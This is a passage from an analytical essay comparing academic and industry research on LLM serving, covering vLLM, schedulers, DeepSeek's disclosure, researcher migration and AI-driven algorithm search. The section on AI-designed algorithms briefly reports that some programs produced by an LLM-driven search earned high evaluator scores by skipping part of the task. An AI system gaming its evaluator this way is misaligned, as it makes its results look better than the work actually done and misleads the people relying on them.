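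Operators adopted vLLM despite poor evaluation because its code was public and, according to Mo, they could measure the improvement themselves within minutes. Poor evaluation does more harm when a system has no usable code, since an operator may have to spend months rebuilding it to learn whether the published gain was real.

### What twenty lines of code could fix

A scheduler decides which waiting request an engine runs next. In *Is the GPU Half-Empty or Half-Full?* (2024), Kossmann, Fontaine and colleagues from MIT and the data company Databricks compared schedulers from research papers with those in widely used software. They found that the published schedulers often performed well but were complex, while the deployed ones were simple but missed easy gains.

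vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM all offered first come, first served. Under this rule, a long prompt that doesn't fit into the remaining memory holds up shorter ones behind it. Researchers had proposed running requests with short answers first, which usually means guessing each answer's length. TRAIL, one published scheduler, predicts it from the model's internal activations, which the scheduler in most engines cannot see. Another requires the operator to train a separate model to rank requests. A third avoids prediction but keeps moving KV caches between the GPU and the server's main memory.

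Kossmann and colleagues wrote a simpler scheduler, called LARRY, in 20 lines of code. It gives each waiting request a score and runs the highest first:

score = α × waiting time − queue length × memory needed

When the queue is short, the second term is small and large requests can run. As the queue grows, large requests move down the order, but the first term moves them back up as they wait. The operator chooses α, and a higher value protects large requests but makes the others wait longer.

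The team tested LARRY with request lengths recorded on Microsoft's Azure, running Llama 3 70B on two H100s and Llama 3 8B on one A100. Compared with the next-best scheduler, LARRY reduced the median wait for the first token by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 and the 95th percentile by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. It even beat a version of TRAIL that was given every answer's length in advance. A second program, 30 lines long, spread requests among several servers and reduced the median time for a complete answer by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

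These gains may not carry over to every service. The prompts were random tokens, so the engine could not reuse cached text. The team also had to modify vLLM before the test because the process that received requests could not keep up with heavy traffic. An operator that installed LARRY without this modification might have noticed little difference.

The study faults both sides. Academics had proposed designs that most operators would struggle to install. The incentive explanation predicts this, because a trained predictor looks more like a research contribution than a new sorting rule does. But reviewers do not always insist on complexity. OSDI accepted LMetric in 2026, although its routing rule only multiplies two numbers.

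The cost incentive explains the deployed schedulers less well, because operators could have saved money by writing those 20 lines themselves. Kossmann and colleagues examined only public software, so the largest companies may have written similar code privately. Smaller operators had less to gain and could wait for someone else to fix the problem. Kossmann, who fixed it, was an MIT researcher working at Databricks at the time.

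### vLLM after its paper

Most of vLLM's growth came after its paper appeared in 2023, which suggests that academics sometimes have a reason to maintain software. Mo, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, joined as project lead once the paper was out and the PagedAttention code was working. The job involved planning releases, reviewing outsiders' code and organising meetings for contributors every two months.

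Much of this work would be hard to publish. Mo describes bugs that appeared only after days of real traffic, such as a leak of a few kilobytes of memory per request. At 100 requests per second, a 4-kilobyte leak adds up to about 35 GB a day and eventually crashes the server. Small changes, such as a misplaced logging statement, could cut throughput by 10 to 20% while every functional test still passed.

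Maintenance could also bring gains as large as those from a new idea. vLLM's throughput rose by a factor of 2.7 in the second half of 2024, thanks to changes such as faster communication between the engine's processes. The original paper had reported two to four times the throughput of other systems. In January 2025 the maintainers released a rewritten engine for testing, which was up to 1.7 times as fast as the old one. They removed the old engine in October.

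The project grew from more than 1,000 contributors in May 2025 to about 2,590 a year later. Mo attributes the growth partly to early decisions that let outsiders add support for a model or chip without understanding the whole engine. AMD, Intel and Amazon then contributed code for their own hardware. The project joined the LF AI & Data Foundation in July 2024 and the PyTorch Foundation in May 2025, which gave it a host independent of Berkeley. Its leaders founded Inferact in January 2026.

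The maintainers also gained some of the insider access that most academics lack. Meta worked with them before it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and eight of Meta's ten official hosting partners for the model ran vLLM.

Mo sums up the conflict: "Research rewards novelty; production rewards reliability." Mo recommends alternating between the two, so that researchers build a prototype, learn from its use and take the new problems back to research. For example, in the Jamba model, only about one layer in eight has a KV cache that grows with the text. Supporting Jamba led to Jenga, a memory manager that treats the layers differently, which Mo's group published at a leading systems conference in 2025.

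Berkeley did reward this work, at least in Mo's case. The dissertation lists leading vLLM as one of its contributions and credits the invention of PagedAttention to the earlier paper. But it also covers several research projects of a more conventional kind, so it doesn't show that a student could earn a doctorate through maintenance alone.

SGLang took a similar path. Its student developers kept improving the engine under the non-profit LMSYS after publishing their paper, and outside companies came to rely on it. Ying Sheng, one of its creators, went to Elon Musk's xAI before co-founding RadixArk, a start-up built around SGLang. The main difference is that SGLang stayed with LMSYS, which its developers had set up, while vLLM's leaders moved it into an established software foundation.

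Both engines are strong evidence that universities can produce lasting software, but weaker evidence that academic rewards sustain it. By 2025, more than 15 full-time engineers from at least six organisations were working on vLLM, and many universities could not afford even one. The students may also have hoped to start a company. The two engines are not typical either. Mo himself says that systems research has many superior projects that nobody adopted, some of them abandoned when their creators graduated.

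### Pay and movement between universities and companies

Start-ups are only one way for researchers to leave universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by linking their publications to Census Bureau employment records. Earlier studies mostly relied on the employers that researchers listed on their papers, so they lost track of people who stopped publishing.

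The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay for the top 1% of earners diverged sharply. The figures below are in 2015 dollars.

| Employer | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | $1.55 million |

The real difference is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. Between the early 2010s and 2021, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. After 2017, large, long-established companies attracted more researchers under 40, while moves to other companies did not increase.

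Akcigit and colleagues compared the output of researchers who left universities for industry with that of researchers who moved between universities. They matched the two groups by field, age and year, and followed them from three years before the move to three years after. Both groups changed jobs, so the comparison avoids bias from any differences between people who move and people who stay.

Researchers who went to industry published about 65% fewer papers per year relative to the comparison group (the estimate was −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−1.04) is about 0.35). They also obtained about six times as many patents, though from a low base, and earned 63% more. Among scientists in all fields, the gain in earnings was 23%.

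These data end before ChatGPT and vLLM existed. They also cover only people who published mostly in AI and adjacent fields, so they probably miss many serving specialists, who tend to publish on operating systems or networks. Pay offers have since become more extreme. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

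Researchers also value being able to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry jobs that allow publishing attract people for about 20% less pay than similar jobs that forbid it. Companies can therefore save on salaries by letting researchers publish, which gives them another reason to make their methods public. The same preference helps universities recruit, but 20% is small compared with the gap between industry and university pay for top researchers. Schneier and Sanders want universities to compete in other ways, including by giving credit towards tenure for maintaining public software.

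### Do companies lead because of whom they hire?

These moves make it harder to explain why companies lead, because they create a selection problem. Suppose ten researchers will each invent an important serving technique in the next five years, wherever they work. If companies hire seven of them, companies will produce 70% of the techniques, even if their production traces and GPUs helped nobody invent anything. Someone who looked only at the results could easily credit the traces and GPUs for a lead that came from hiring.

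*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that companies select promising people. The economists studied researchers who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores for rejected papers as well, so they could compare accepted researchers with rejected ones who had similar scores, careers and backgrounds. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies within three years by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

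Companies therefore rely partly on academic papers to find people to hire. In a larger dataset of computer scientists, those who later joined the six companies had increased their publication rate faster than those who took tenure-track jobs. The companies may have picked the most productive researchers, or people who wanted to work there may have published more to get hired.

Five years after the move, researchers who had joined the companies were publishing about 57% less than the tenure-track group. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that such moves deprive the public of about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. But companies may keep their researchers' best work private, so fewer papers don't necessarily mean fewer ideas. Patents don't settle the matter because they measure new processes poorly, so neither study can show whether people become better inventors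 after they join a company.

Both studies also cover a different group of companies from premise 1. Their six top employers are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Several prominent inventors of serving techniques moved to smaller companies after doing their best-known academic work. Kwon co-founded Inferact, and FlashAttention's first author, Tri Dao, became chief scientist of Together AI while teaching at Princeton. If people like them produce the next important techniques, selection will favour companies in general, but not necessarily frontier labs and hyperscalers.

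A large serving bill also gives a company a reason to outbid universities for leading researchers. An operator that spends $5 billion a year on serving could hire 20 of them and pay each one $1.5 million a year more than a university would. It would recover the extra $30 million if together they cut the bill by 0.6%. A large bill could therefore cause a research lead mainly through hiring, in which case giving universities better data would do little to close the gap.

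Researchers might also leave for better computing facilities, in which case more GPUs would help universities keep them. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) lacked salary data, so it could not separate pay from other reasons for moving. Akcigit and colleagues measured pay but not how much compute each researcher could use before and after a move. The pay gap shows that universities are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show how many researchers would stay if they had the hardware they wanted.

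### Older complaints about systems and database research

Systems researchers worried about their relevance long before language models existed. In a talk titled *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant*, Pike (2000) complained that the field wrote papers instead of software and measured existing systems instead of building new ones. He worked at Bell Labs, an industrial laboratory, and criticized much of industry as well as universities.

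Pike thought researchers had largely stopped presenting new operating systems mainly because of the scale of modern systems. He estimated that 90 to 95% of the work on Plan 9, his group's operating system, went into complying with outside standards. vLLM's maintainers have a similar burden because they support more than 100 model designs on several makes of chip. Pike also named start-ups as academia's main competitors for ideas, money and students. He wanted universities to let students contribute to long-term projects, and the field to measure success by ideas rather than just papers and money.

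Some of Pike's critics disagreed with him about what counts as systems research. In *Whither systems research?* (2004), the engineer Bryan Cantrill accepted most of Pike's conclusions but thought he paid too much attention to the parts of a system that users see. Cantrill wanted researchers to question old assumptions about the parts users don't see. PagedAttention is an example of such work. It changed how an engine stores its cache, while vLLM kept an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so developers could switch without rewriting their applications.

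Database researchers had similar worries. *Where Does Academic Database Research Go From Here?* (2025) describes two conference panels that Wu and Castro Fernandez organised on what academics could still do better than companies. The panels began from the argument that conventional databases are mature, so further research brings only small gains and academics cannot compete with industry on them. One participant contrasted company projects of 600 people with academic projects of two students working for two years (about two and a half days' work for 600 people).

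Another panellist said that reviewers may put too much weight on beating an existing system and so reject early ideas that could matter more later. Others saw academic freedom as an advantage, because companies plan three or four quarters ahead and universities about five years. Some members of the field rejected the premise, and one called the panel part of a "sorry tradition of needless negativity". Such criticism dates back to at least 1995, when, as Wu and Castro Fernandez note, David DeWitt asked in a keynote whether database systems were "road kill on the information superhighway".

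A shortage of AI chips cannot explain complaints from 1995 or 2000, but it could have made an old problem worse. The earlier pessimists were also not always right. In 2000, Pike put the odds of success for a brilliant new systems project at essentially zero, but later that year the University of Illinois began LLVM, now a standard toolkit for building compilers. Cambridge followed with Xen, which let many customers share one machine in early cloud computing, and Berkeley with the data-processing engine Spark. Students played leading roles in all three projects, and companies later took on much of the maintenance, as they did with vLLM.

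Coding agents may now ease the shortage of labour that Pike described. Kenneth Birman of Cornell, another speaker at EuroSys OSCAR, writes in his talk abstract that they are transforming work on complex software that used to require a lot of expertise. Two students with these agents can probably build and maintain much more than two students could in 2000. Birman also warns that the agents may tie researchers to ideas the models have already learned, making it harder to develop something truly new.

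## Compute or incentives: cases that separate the explanations

Coding agents may let two students do the work of a larger team, but they don't provide GPUs, production traces or a serving bill to reduce. Large operators have all three, so comparing a typical operator with a typical university group can't show which of the three matters. Premise 4 is that the gain from cheaper serving and insider access together cause the companies' lead. The best way to test it is to look at cases in which one factor changed much more than the others.

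### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a university group gets something it lacked. The compute and incentive explanations predict different results.

| What the group gets | Compute explanation | Incentive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More accelerators, with the same academic rewards | Its methods improve, most of all where experiments need many GPUs | It publishes more, but operators adopt few of the results |
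| Production traces, with the same accelerators | It improves only what a few GPUs can test | Little changes unless reviewers reward realistic work |
| Neither, but a joint project with an operator | Little changes | It works on what would save the operator money, and the operator deploys more of it |

If premise 4 is right and universities trail partly because they cannot see real traffic, giving them traffic traces should lead to better methods, even without new GPUs or rewards.

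Paper counts are a poor way to separate the two explanations, because a group with more GPUs will probably publish more under either one. It is more informative to check whether operators adopt the methods. Joint projects rarely separate the explanations as cleanly as the table suggests, because an operator usually shares its traces and lends GPUs too.

### DeepSeek's disclosure and the SGLang reproduction

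In early 2025 DeepSeek showed outsiders more about how to serve very large models, but didn't give them more hardware. Over about a week it released much of its serving software, then described the whole system. The releases included a program that balances work among experts, measurements of how the system overlaps computation with communication, and a file system that can store KV caches.

The description covered 24 hours of traffic to DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. That makes about 1,800 GPUs on average. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them already cached, and 168 billion output tokens. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service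 must have been writing about 93,000 answers at a time on average.

DeepSeek calculated that charging R1's price for every token would have brought in $562,027 that day, 545% more than its costs. The costs were therefore about $87,000, or $2 per GPU-hour.

About nine weeks later, the SGLang team published its reproduction. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes tests on 12 servers with eight H100s each. The team tested each phase separately, prefill on four servers and decode on nine, and assumed that the other phase could always keep up.

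| Tokens per second per server | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service | 32,206, without cached text | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's own test | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang as measured | 50,302 | 22,282, with shorter texts |
| SGLang with a simulated improvement | 59,337 | 17,373 |

The team's main claim was that SGLang nearly matched DeepSeek, trailing by about 6% in prefill and 6.6% in decode, but both figures depend on simulation. For prefill, the team assumed that tokens spread evenly over the experts. Without that assumption, SGLang was 20% slower than DeepSeek's test. For decode, the team simulated DeepSeek's extra module for guessing tokens ahead, which SGLang could not yet fully use in this setup, and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right. SGLang's measured decode figure looks higher than DeepSeek's only because SGLang's test used texts half as long and batches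 twice as large.

The comparison is also with DeepSeek's test, not its live service, which had to handle real users. SGLang took two to five seconds to produce the first token and about 100 milliseconds for each later one, which LMSYS considered too slow for real-time use.

The tests on the 96 H100s help separate the effect of disclosure from that of hardware. The team also ran an older arrangement on the same machines, in which pairs of servers split the model. The new arrangement was up to 3.3 times as fast in prefill and 5.2 times as fast in decode. Because the GPUs were the same, the gain came from software, much of it DeepSeek's. The speedup is an upper limit on the effect of disclosure, because the team did a lot of its own engineering and the separation of prefill from decode was already public.

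Four months later the team tried better hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each GPU had 3.8 times the prefill throughput and 4.8 times the decode throughput of an H100. Part of that gain came from storing numbers in fewer bits. With the older number formats, the gains work out to about 2.7 and 3.3 times, including any software improvements made in the meantime. At the November 2026 rents quoted earlier, a GPU of this generation costs about 3.2 times as much as an H100, so with the older formats the new hardware would have produced roughly as many tokens per dollar as the old.

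Improving software can matter even more when the software performs poorly at first. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers made the later model DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips within 26 days of its release. AMD had the chips from the first day and a strong reason to fix the software, because it wanted to sell more of them. But the starting point was so poor that we can infer little from this speedup about how much a well-tuned engine could gain.

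The SGLang case has several confounders. SGLang ran on H100s, while DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. The H800's links to other GPUs in the same server are less than half as fast, yet SGLang was still slightly slower than DeepSeek. DeepSeek also spread decode over about twice as many servers, which LMSYS suggests made its expert calculations more efficient. The SGLang team had help from engineers at Nvidia, LinkedIn and Atlas Cloud, which supplied the cluster, so it was not a typical university group.

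Part of the remaining gap came from missing traffic data. A few experts get most of the tokens, so some GPUs wait while others work. DeepSeek's balancer copies the busy experts and spreads the copies across GPUs, which raised SGLang's throughput by a factor of 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode. Placing the copies well requires knowing which experts will be busy. The SGLang team had no live statistics, so it used ones that matched its test data. An operator would have to predict them from past traffic, which outsiders don't have.

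Load balancing still needed work more than a year after the balancer was published, when LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) introduced new ways to even out the load.

The case supports the access half of premise 4, because outsiders with the same GPUs did much better once they knew how DeepSeek's system worked. It also supports the compute explanation to some extent, because anyone could read DeepSeek's disclosure for free, but only a team with a large cluster could check that the system worked at this scale.

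### Public machines without a serving business

Public supercomputers come closest to a test of compute alone. They give researchers GPUs but leave academic rewards as they were.

Britain's AI Research Resource is a recent example. Its first stage cost £250 million. Its larger machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about three times as many as DeepSeek used on average to serve its models. The consultancy London Economics evaluated this stage for the government and, according to Salmon, found that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that the machines had met demand during the period. About two fifths of users said their access had led to innovations, new products or new services.

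Salmon reports no results specific to serving, so the evaluation cannot show whether more GPUs produce better serving methods. It also relies partly on users' accounts of their own projects, without a comparison group of similar researchers who got no access. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won time on the machine with those who narrowly missed it, checking whose methods operators adopted.

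A single group can also use only a small part of the machine. If all 414 university projects had run on Isambard-AI at once, each would have had about 13 chips. One access route, meant for first-time users and for testing code, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months, according to Startup Networks. That would run the SGLang team's 96-GPU cluster for just over four days, or a single eight-GPU server for 52 days. This is enough to test a scheduler properly, but hardly enough to develop a large system. As with the larger awards, successful applicants get no money from UKRI, the public research funder.

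American national laboratories had large machines much earlier. Oak Ridge's Summit ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024. All eight main serving techniques appeared in those years, and none came from a national laboratory. This is evidence against the simplest form of the compute explanation. However, the laboratories lacked several things besides the cost incentive. Summit's managers gave its time mainly to scientific simulation, its queues suited batch jobs, and few researchers outside companies had a large language model worth serving before 2022.

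Some public clusters in Switzerland run services for users. OpenTela, which ETH Zurich helped to develop, serves over a thousand researchers on academic clusters. *Autopoiesis* (2026), a study of scheduling, takes its example from the Swiss AI Center, where a cluster with several types of GPU serves several models. Neither service sells tokens, but their operators have reason to care about efficiency because they have a fixed amount of hardware and people waiting to use it. This kind of cost incentive depends on running a service, which public institutions can do as well as companies.

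The academic services are tiny compared with DeepSeek's, which limits what anyone can learn from them. OpenTela averaged about 260 tokens per second. At DeepSeek's speed per user, that is enough to generate a dozen answers at once, compared with 93,000 for DeepSeek.

### What researchers did with released traces

Traces are the opposite case, because a company that releases them gives outsiders data without giving them GPUs. In 2011, long before language models became popular, Google published a month of records from a cluster of about 12,500 machines, showing when jobs arrived and how much processing and memory they used.

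Charles Reiss of Berkeley and colleagues analysed the trace and found that jobs and machines varied far more than many schedulers assumed. A common design divided each machine into identical slots, which wasted a lot of capacity when one job needed much memory and another needed almost none. In 2016 a team mainly from Cambridge used the same trace to test Firmament, a scheduler for very large clusters, on a simulated cluster of the same size, 12,500 machines. No university could have provided that many machines for the experiment, but the trace and a simulator partly made up for the lack.

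Serving researchers have used traces in a similar way. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) says that current benchmarking relies on production traces because they capture bursts and the structure of conversations. One such trace is BurstGPT, a public record of requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The work that followed includes the 20-line scheduler from MIT and Databricks, whose developers needed only a Microsoft trace and three GPUs to test it. ServeGen showed that researchers without such data can badly misjudge a system.

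So traces led to better methods without many new GPUs, as premise 4 predicts. There is less evidence that operators adopted those methods, which matters for the incentive explanation. Also, because the 20-line scheduler is linked to Databricks, its developers may have had private data as well as public data.

It is also hard to say how much of this research the traces caused. They appeared at about the same time as good open models and engines, and a researcher who cites BurstGPT might have written much the same paper with synthetic requests. Today's traces may become outdated too, because *GenAI for Systems* predicts that schedulers will face new patterns as reasoning models vary how much they compute for each answer.

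### Working with an operator

Joint projects with operators have a better deployment record than university-only projects. In the count of OSDI papers, four of the nine mixed teams reported production use, compared with one of the six university teams. USENIX's abstracts describe what two of the operators contributed.

Prism, from UCLA, Berkeley, ByteDance and others, began with an analysis of production traces. The team found that groups of models in a large service become busy together, and that the groups change over time. Dividing GPU memory among the models in fixed shares therefore wastes space. Prism moves memory from quiet models to busy ones. A researcher serving a single model on a university cluster would have had no reason to think of this design.

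LMetric, the scheduler from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Alibaba, needed little compute for the idea itself. Earlier schedulers typically added two numbers for each machine, the new prompt tokens P and the batch size B, with a weight for each:

score = aP + bB

An operator has to choose a and b, and the best choice depends on the traffic. If the scheduler multiplies the two terms instead, the score is ab × PB. The factor ab is the same for every machine, so it doesn't affect which machine has the lowest score, and the operator has nothing to tune. The team also worked out when the method could fail and found those conditions extremely rare. Someone could have derived the formula with pencil and paper, but only an operator could report, as Alibaba did, that it worked on part of the live service.

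These cases fit the incentive explanation, because the operators got systems they could use. They fit the access claim equally well, and they don't rule out the compute explanation, because operators can lend hardware. The selection problem applies here too, because Alibaba may have picked partners that would have done well anyway.

Minjia Zhang, who had moved from Microsoft to the University of Illinois, also said that students could work with company data through internships, but agreed that companies and universities should work together more (Chung, 2026, *Where does systems and networking go in the age of AI?*).

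### Chinese companies under export limits

American rules have restricted exports of Nvidia's fastest chips to China since October 2022. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, have still become leading sources of public work on serving, though they should have fallen behind if compute were all that mattered.

A shortage of GPUs may have strengthened the incentive to cut costs, because an operator that cannot get more GPUs can use the ones it frees to serve waiting customers. By DeepSeek's own figures, a GPU cost $2 an hour and would have brought in about $12.90 an hour at R1's prices. A 1% improvement in efficiency would therefore have been worth about $870 a day in lower costs, but up to $5,600 a day in extra sales. DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower because much of its service was free, so the real difference was smaller.

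The restrictions also influenced which methods companies developed. The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek a strong reason to hide communication delays. It split each batch in two so that one half could compute while the other exchanged data. SGLang used the same method on H100s, which have faster links, and still gained 27 to 35% in prefill.

The H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, is an even clearer case. It has roughly a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group tuned DeepSeek-R1 for it. The paper says H20s were widely available, so the company could run them in very large clusters. Each eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens and produced 5,700 output tokens per second.

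Ant Group's prefill speed of 16,500 tokens per second works out to about 52% of the peak 8-bit speed of eight H20s. This estimate leaves attention aside and counts about 74 billion operations per token, because DeepSeek's models use 37 billion weights for each token. The same calculation gives 23% for SGLang's measured result on H100s and 29% for DeepSeek's test on H800s, so operators with worse chips seem to have used them more fully.

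But a slow chip is easier to keep busy. If arithmetic takes seven times as long, memory and network delays matter much less, even when the software is no better. Some of the difference between 52% and 23% must come from this, but the figures don't show how much.

The wider comparison has confounders too. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, but many other Chinese developers faced the same limits and produced nothing comparable. Chinese companies also tend to publish their models and methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, so Chinese companies may look stronger only because more of their work is public. Scarcity is also relative, since DeepSeek's 1,800 GPUs were few for a company with its traffic but almost nineteen times as many as the SGLang team borrowed.

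Universities have been short of GPUs for years without getting the same benefit, because scarcity strengthens the cost incentive only for an organisation that can sell or use what it saves. When a doctoral student waits three days for a GPU, no customers are waiting to pay for the time a better method would free. Scarcity can still lead academics to useful ideas, as the slow network did for the DistServe team, but their reward remains a paper.

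### Algorithms designed by AI

AI tools that search for better algorithms could reduce the amount of compute and labour that serving research needs. The best-known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then propose changes to the code. The system scores each version, keeps a varied set of good ones and prompts the models to improve them.

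AlphaEvolve produced a new scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which Google DeepMind said recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. For a company that spends $5 billion a year on serving, 0.7% would be $35 million. The rule covers all kinds of jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about serving. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey by Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), compares AI-designed schedulers and finds that only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

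*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, says that only a handful of industrial laboratories have the computing resources to reproduce AlphaEvolve's results. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is much more encouraging for universities. The team, all at Berkeley, used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on eleven research problems, four of them close to serving. Each search cost at most $20.

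| Problem | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing experts across GPUs | As even as a frontier lab's private code, and faster | 5 hours | Up to $10 |
| Deciding which GPUs run which models | 18.5% cheaper than a published method | 40 minutes | Up to $5 |
| Reordering database rows so that prompts share more cached text | Similar reuse, with the ordering done at least 3 times as fast | 1 hour | Up to $7 |
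| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, but 14.2% worse at predicting text | 12 hours | Up to $20 |

The expert balancer gives a rare look at a frontier lab's private code. DeepSeek's public version took about 540 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement. It went through the experts one by one, from busiest to least busy, and gave each to the GPU with the lightest load. The unnamed lab's version took 19.6 milliseconds, and OpenEvolve's took 3.7. The speedup over the lab's version is fivefold in the paper's text but only twofold in its summary table.

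Both fast versions assign experts in a zigzag. Suppose four GPUs must share eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The program assigns the first four experts to GPUs 1 to 4 and the next four to GPUs 4 to 1. Each GPU then has a total load of 9, and the program doesn't have to search for the least loaded GPU at each step. OpenEvolve found this pattern by itself. The lab's code was not public, so the models had probably not seen it in training.

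The lab evidently had a private lead, since its code was almost 28 times as fast as DeepSeek's. But the value of that lead depends on how often the calculation runs. Suppose an operator with a $5 billion annual bill rebalances every ten minutes, and serving stops during the calculation. Cutting the calculation from 540 to 19.6 milliseconds saves 0.09% of the time, or about $4.3 million a year. Cutting it further to 3.7 milliseconds saves only about $130,000 more. These figures are probably too high, because an engine can do the calculation in the background. The lab therefore had little reason to continue, whereas a fivefold speedup over a frontier lab is an attractive result for a paper.

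A fast balancer would be more useful if it let operators rebalance much more often. The Berkeley team did not test this on a live service. It used a 168-line simulator, with loads based on ShareGPT and a set of school mathematics problems.

Cheng and colleagues stress that such a search is only as good as its evaluator. Some programs in their tests got high scores by skipping a stage of the task, and others worked only on the traces they had been tuned for. An evaluator that measured only average throughput could easily favour a scheduler that never served long prompts. The compute each evaluation takes also matters, because a search may need hundreds of attempts. The failed search for a way to compress weights used GPUs heavily, whereas a simulator for scheduling can run on an ordinary processor. The tests used models from 2025, and the team describes its results as a lower bound.

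The tools also leave much of the work to people. In a survey of 31 doctoral students in systems research, designing algorithms took 21.5% of their time and evaluating them took 20.1%. The rest goes to choosing the problem, building the evaluator and writing the paper. If AI designed and evaluated algorithms instantly, a project would still take 58% as long, so research would go at most 1.7 times as fast. Cheng and colleagues say setting up a search usually took them between a few hours and a few days. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to find goals that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

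*Autopoiesis*, the study set at the Swiss AI Center, goes further by having a language model rewrite the scheduling policy as traffic changes. In one comparison, a simpler policy spent 69.5 seconds planning and rearranging the GPUs, but it kept using an outdated plan and took 399.9 seconds to serve the requests. The policy rewritten by the language model spent 121.8 seconds planning and rearranging but only about 267 seconds serving, so its total time was about 17% lower. A system like this needs continuous real traffic, which again favours whoever runs a service.

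AI-designed algorithms therefore weaken the compute explanation for problems that a simulator can represent, such as scheduling and routing. They make access to traffic data more important, because a company can use its own to build an evaluator. Google did this in its scheduler search, using a simulator based on past workloads in its data centres. Companies can use the same cheap tools as universities, and they have more to gain from each improvement.

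### Why the effects may not have separate sizes

Asking whether compute or incentives matter more assumes that each contributes separately. That may be wrong if each is useful mainly in combination with the other. The numbers below are invented and stand for how much useful serving research a group produces.

| | Weak incentives | Strong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 1 | 3 |
| Much compute | 2 | 10 |

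If the group gets compute first, its output rises from 1 to 2, and better incentives then raise it to 10, so compute seems to have added 1 and incentives 8. If the group gets the incentives first, they add 2 and compute adds 7. The total gain is 9 either way, but 6 of it appears only when the group has both.

Averaging over the two orders gives 4 for compute and 5 for incentives, but those averages describe no actual group. A public laboratory that already has a large machine would gain 8 from better incentives. A team like SGLang's, which already had users and a reason to improve its engine, would gain 7 from more GPUs. People studying these two groups would therefore disagree about whether compute or incentives matter more, and each would be right about their own case.

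Mixture-of-experts models make this kind of interaction likely because they need far more users than ordinary models to get the same savings from batching (Aleph Alpha, *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, 2025). Serving them efficiently therefore takes both a big cluster and many users.

In the SGLang tests, splitting each decode batch in two raised throughput by 25.5% with 256 requests per GPU but lowered it by 27% with 32. A university group with plenty of GPUs but few users could have tried the method, measured a loss and abandoned it. Its experiment would have been sound, but the group would have reached the wrong conclusion about what large operators need. It could have filled larger batches with synthetic requests if it had known to test at that size.

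The example in the table also leaves out insider access. Three factors have eight combinations and six possible orders, and the cases above cover only a few of them. Compute and incentives also can't always change separately. The export limits left Chinese companies with fewer chips, which gave them more to gain from using each one well.

Premise 4 is that companies lead because of the cost incentive and access, with no mention of compute. Leaving out compute hardly matters for an idea like LMetric's formula, but it does matter for DeepSeek's system, because even a team with the published code, a popular engine and help from Nvidia had to borrow 96 GPUs.
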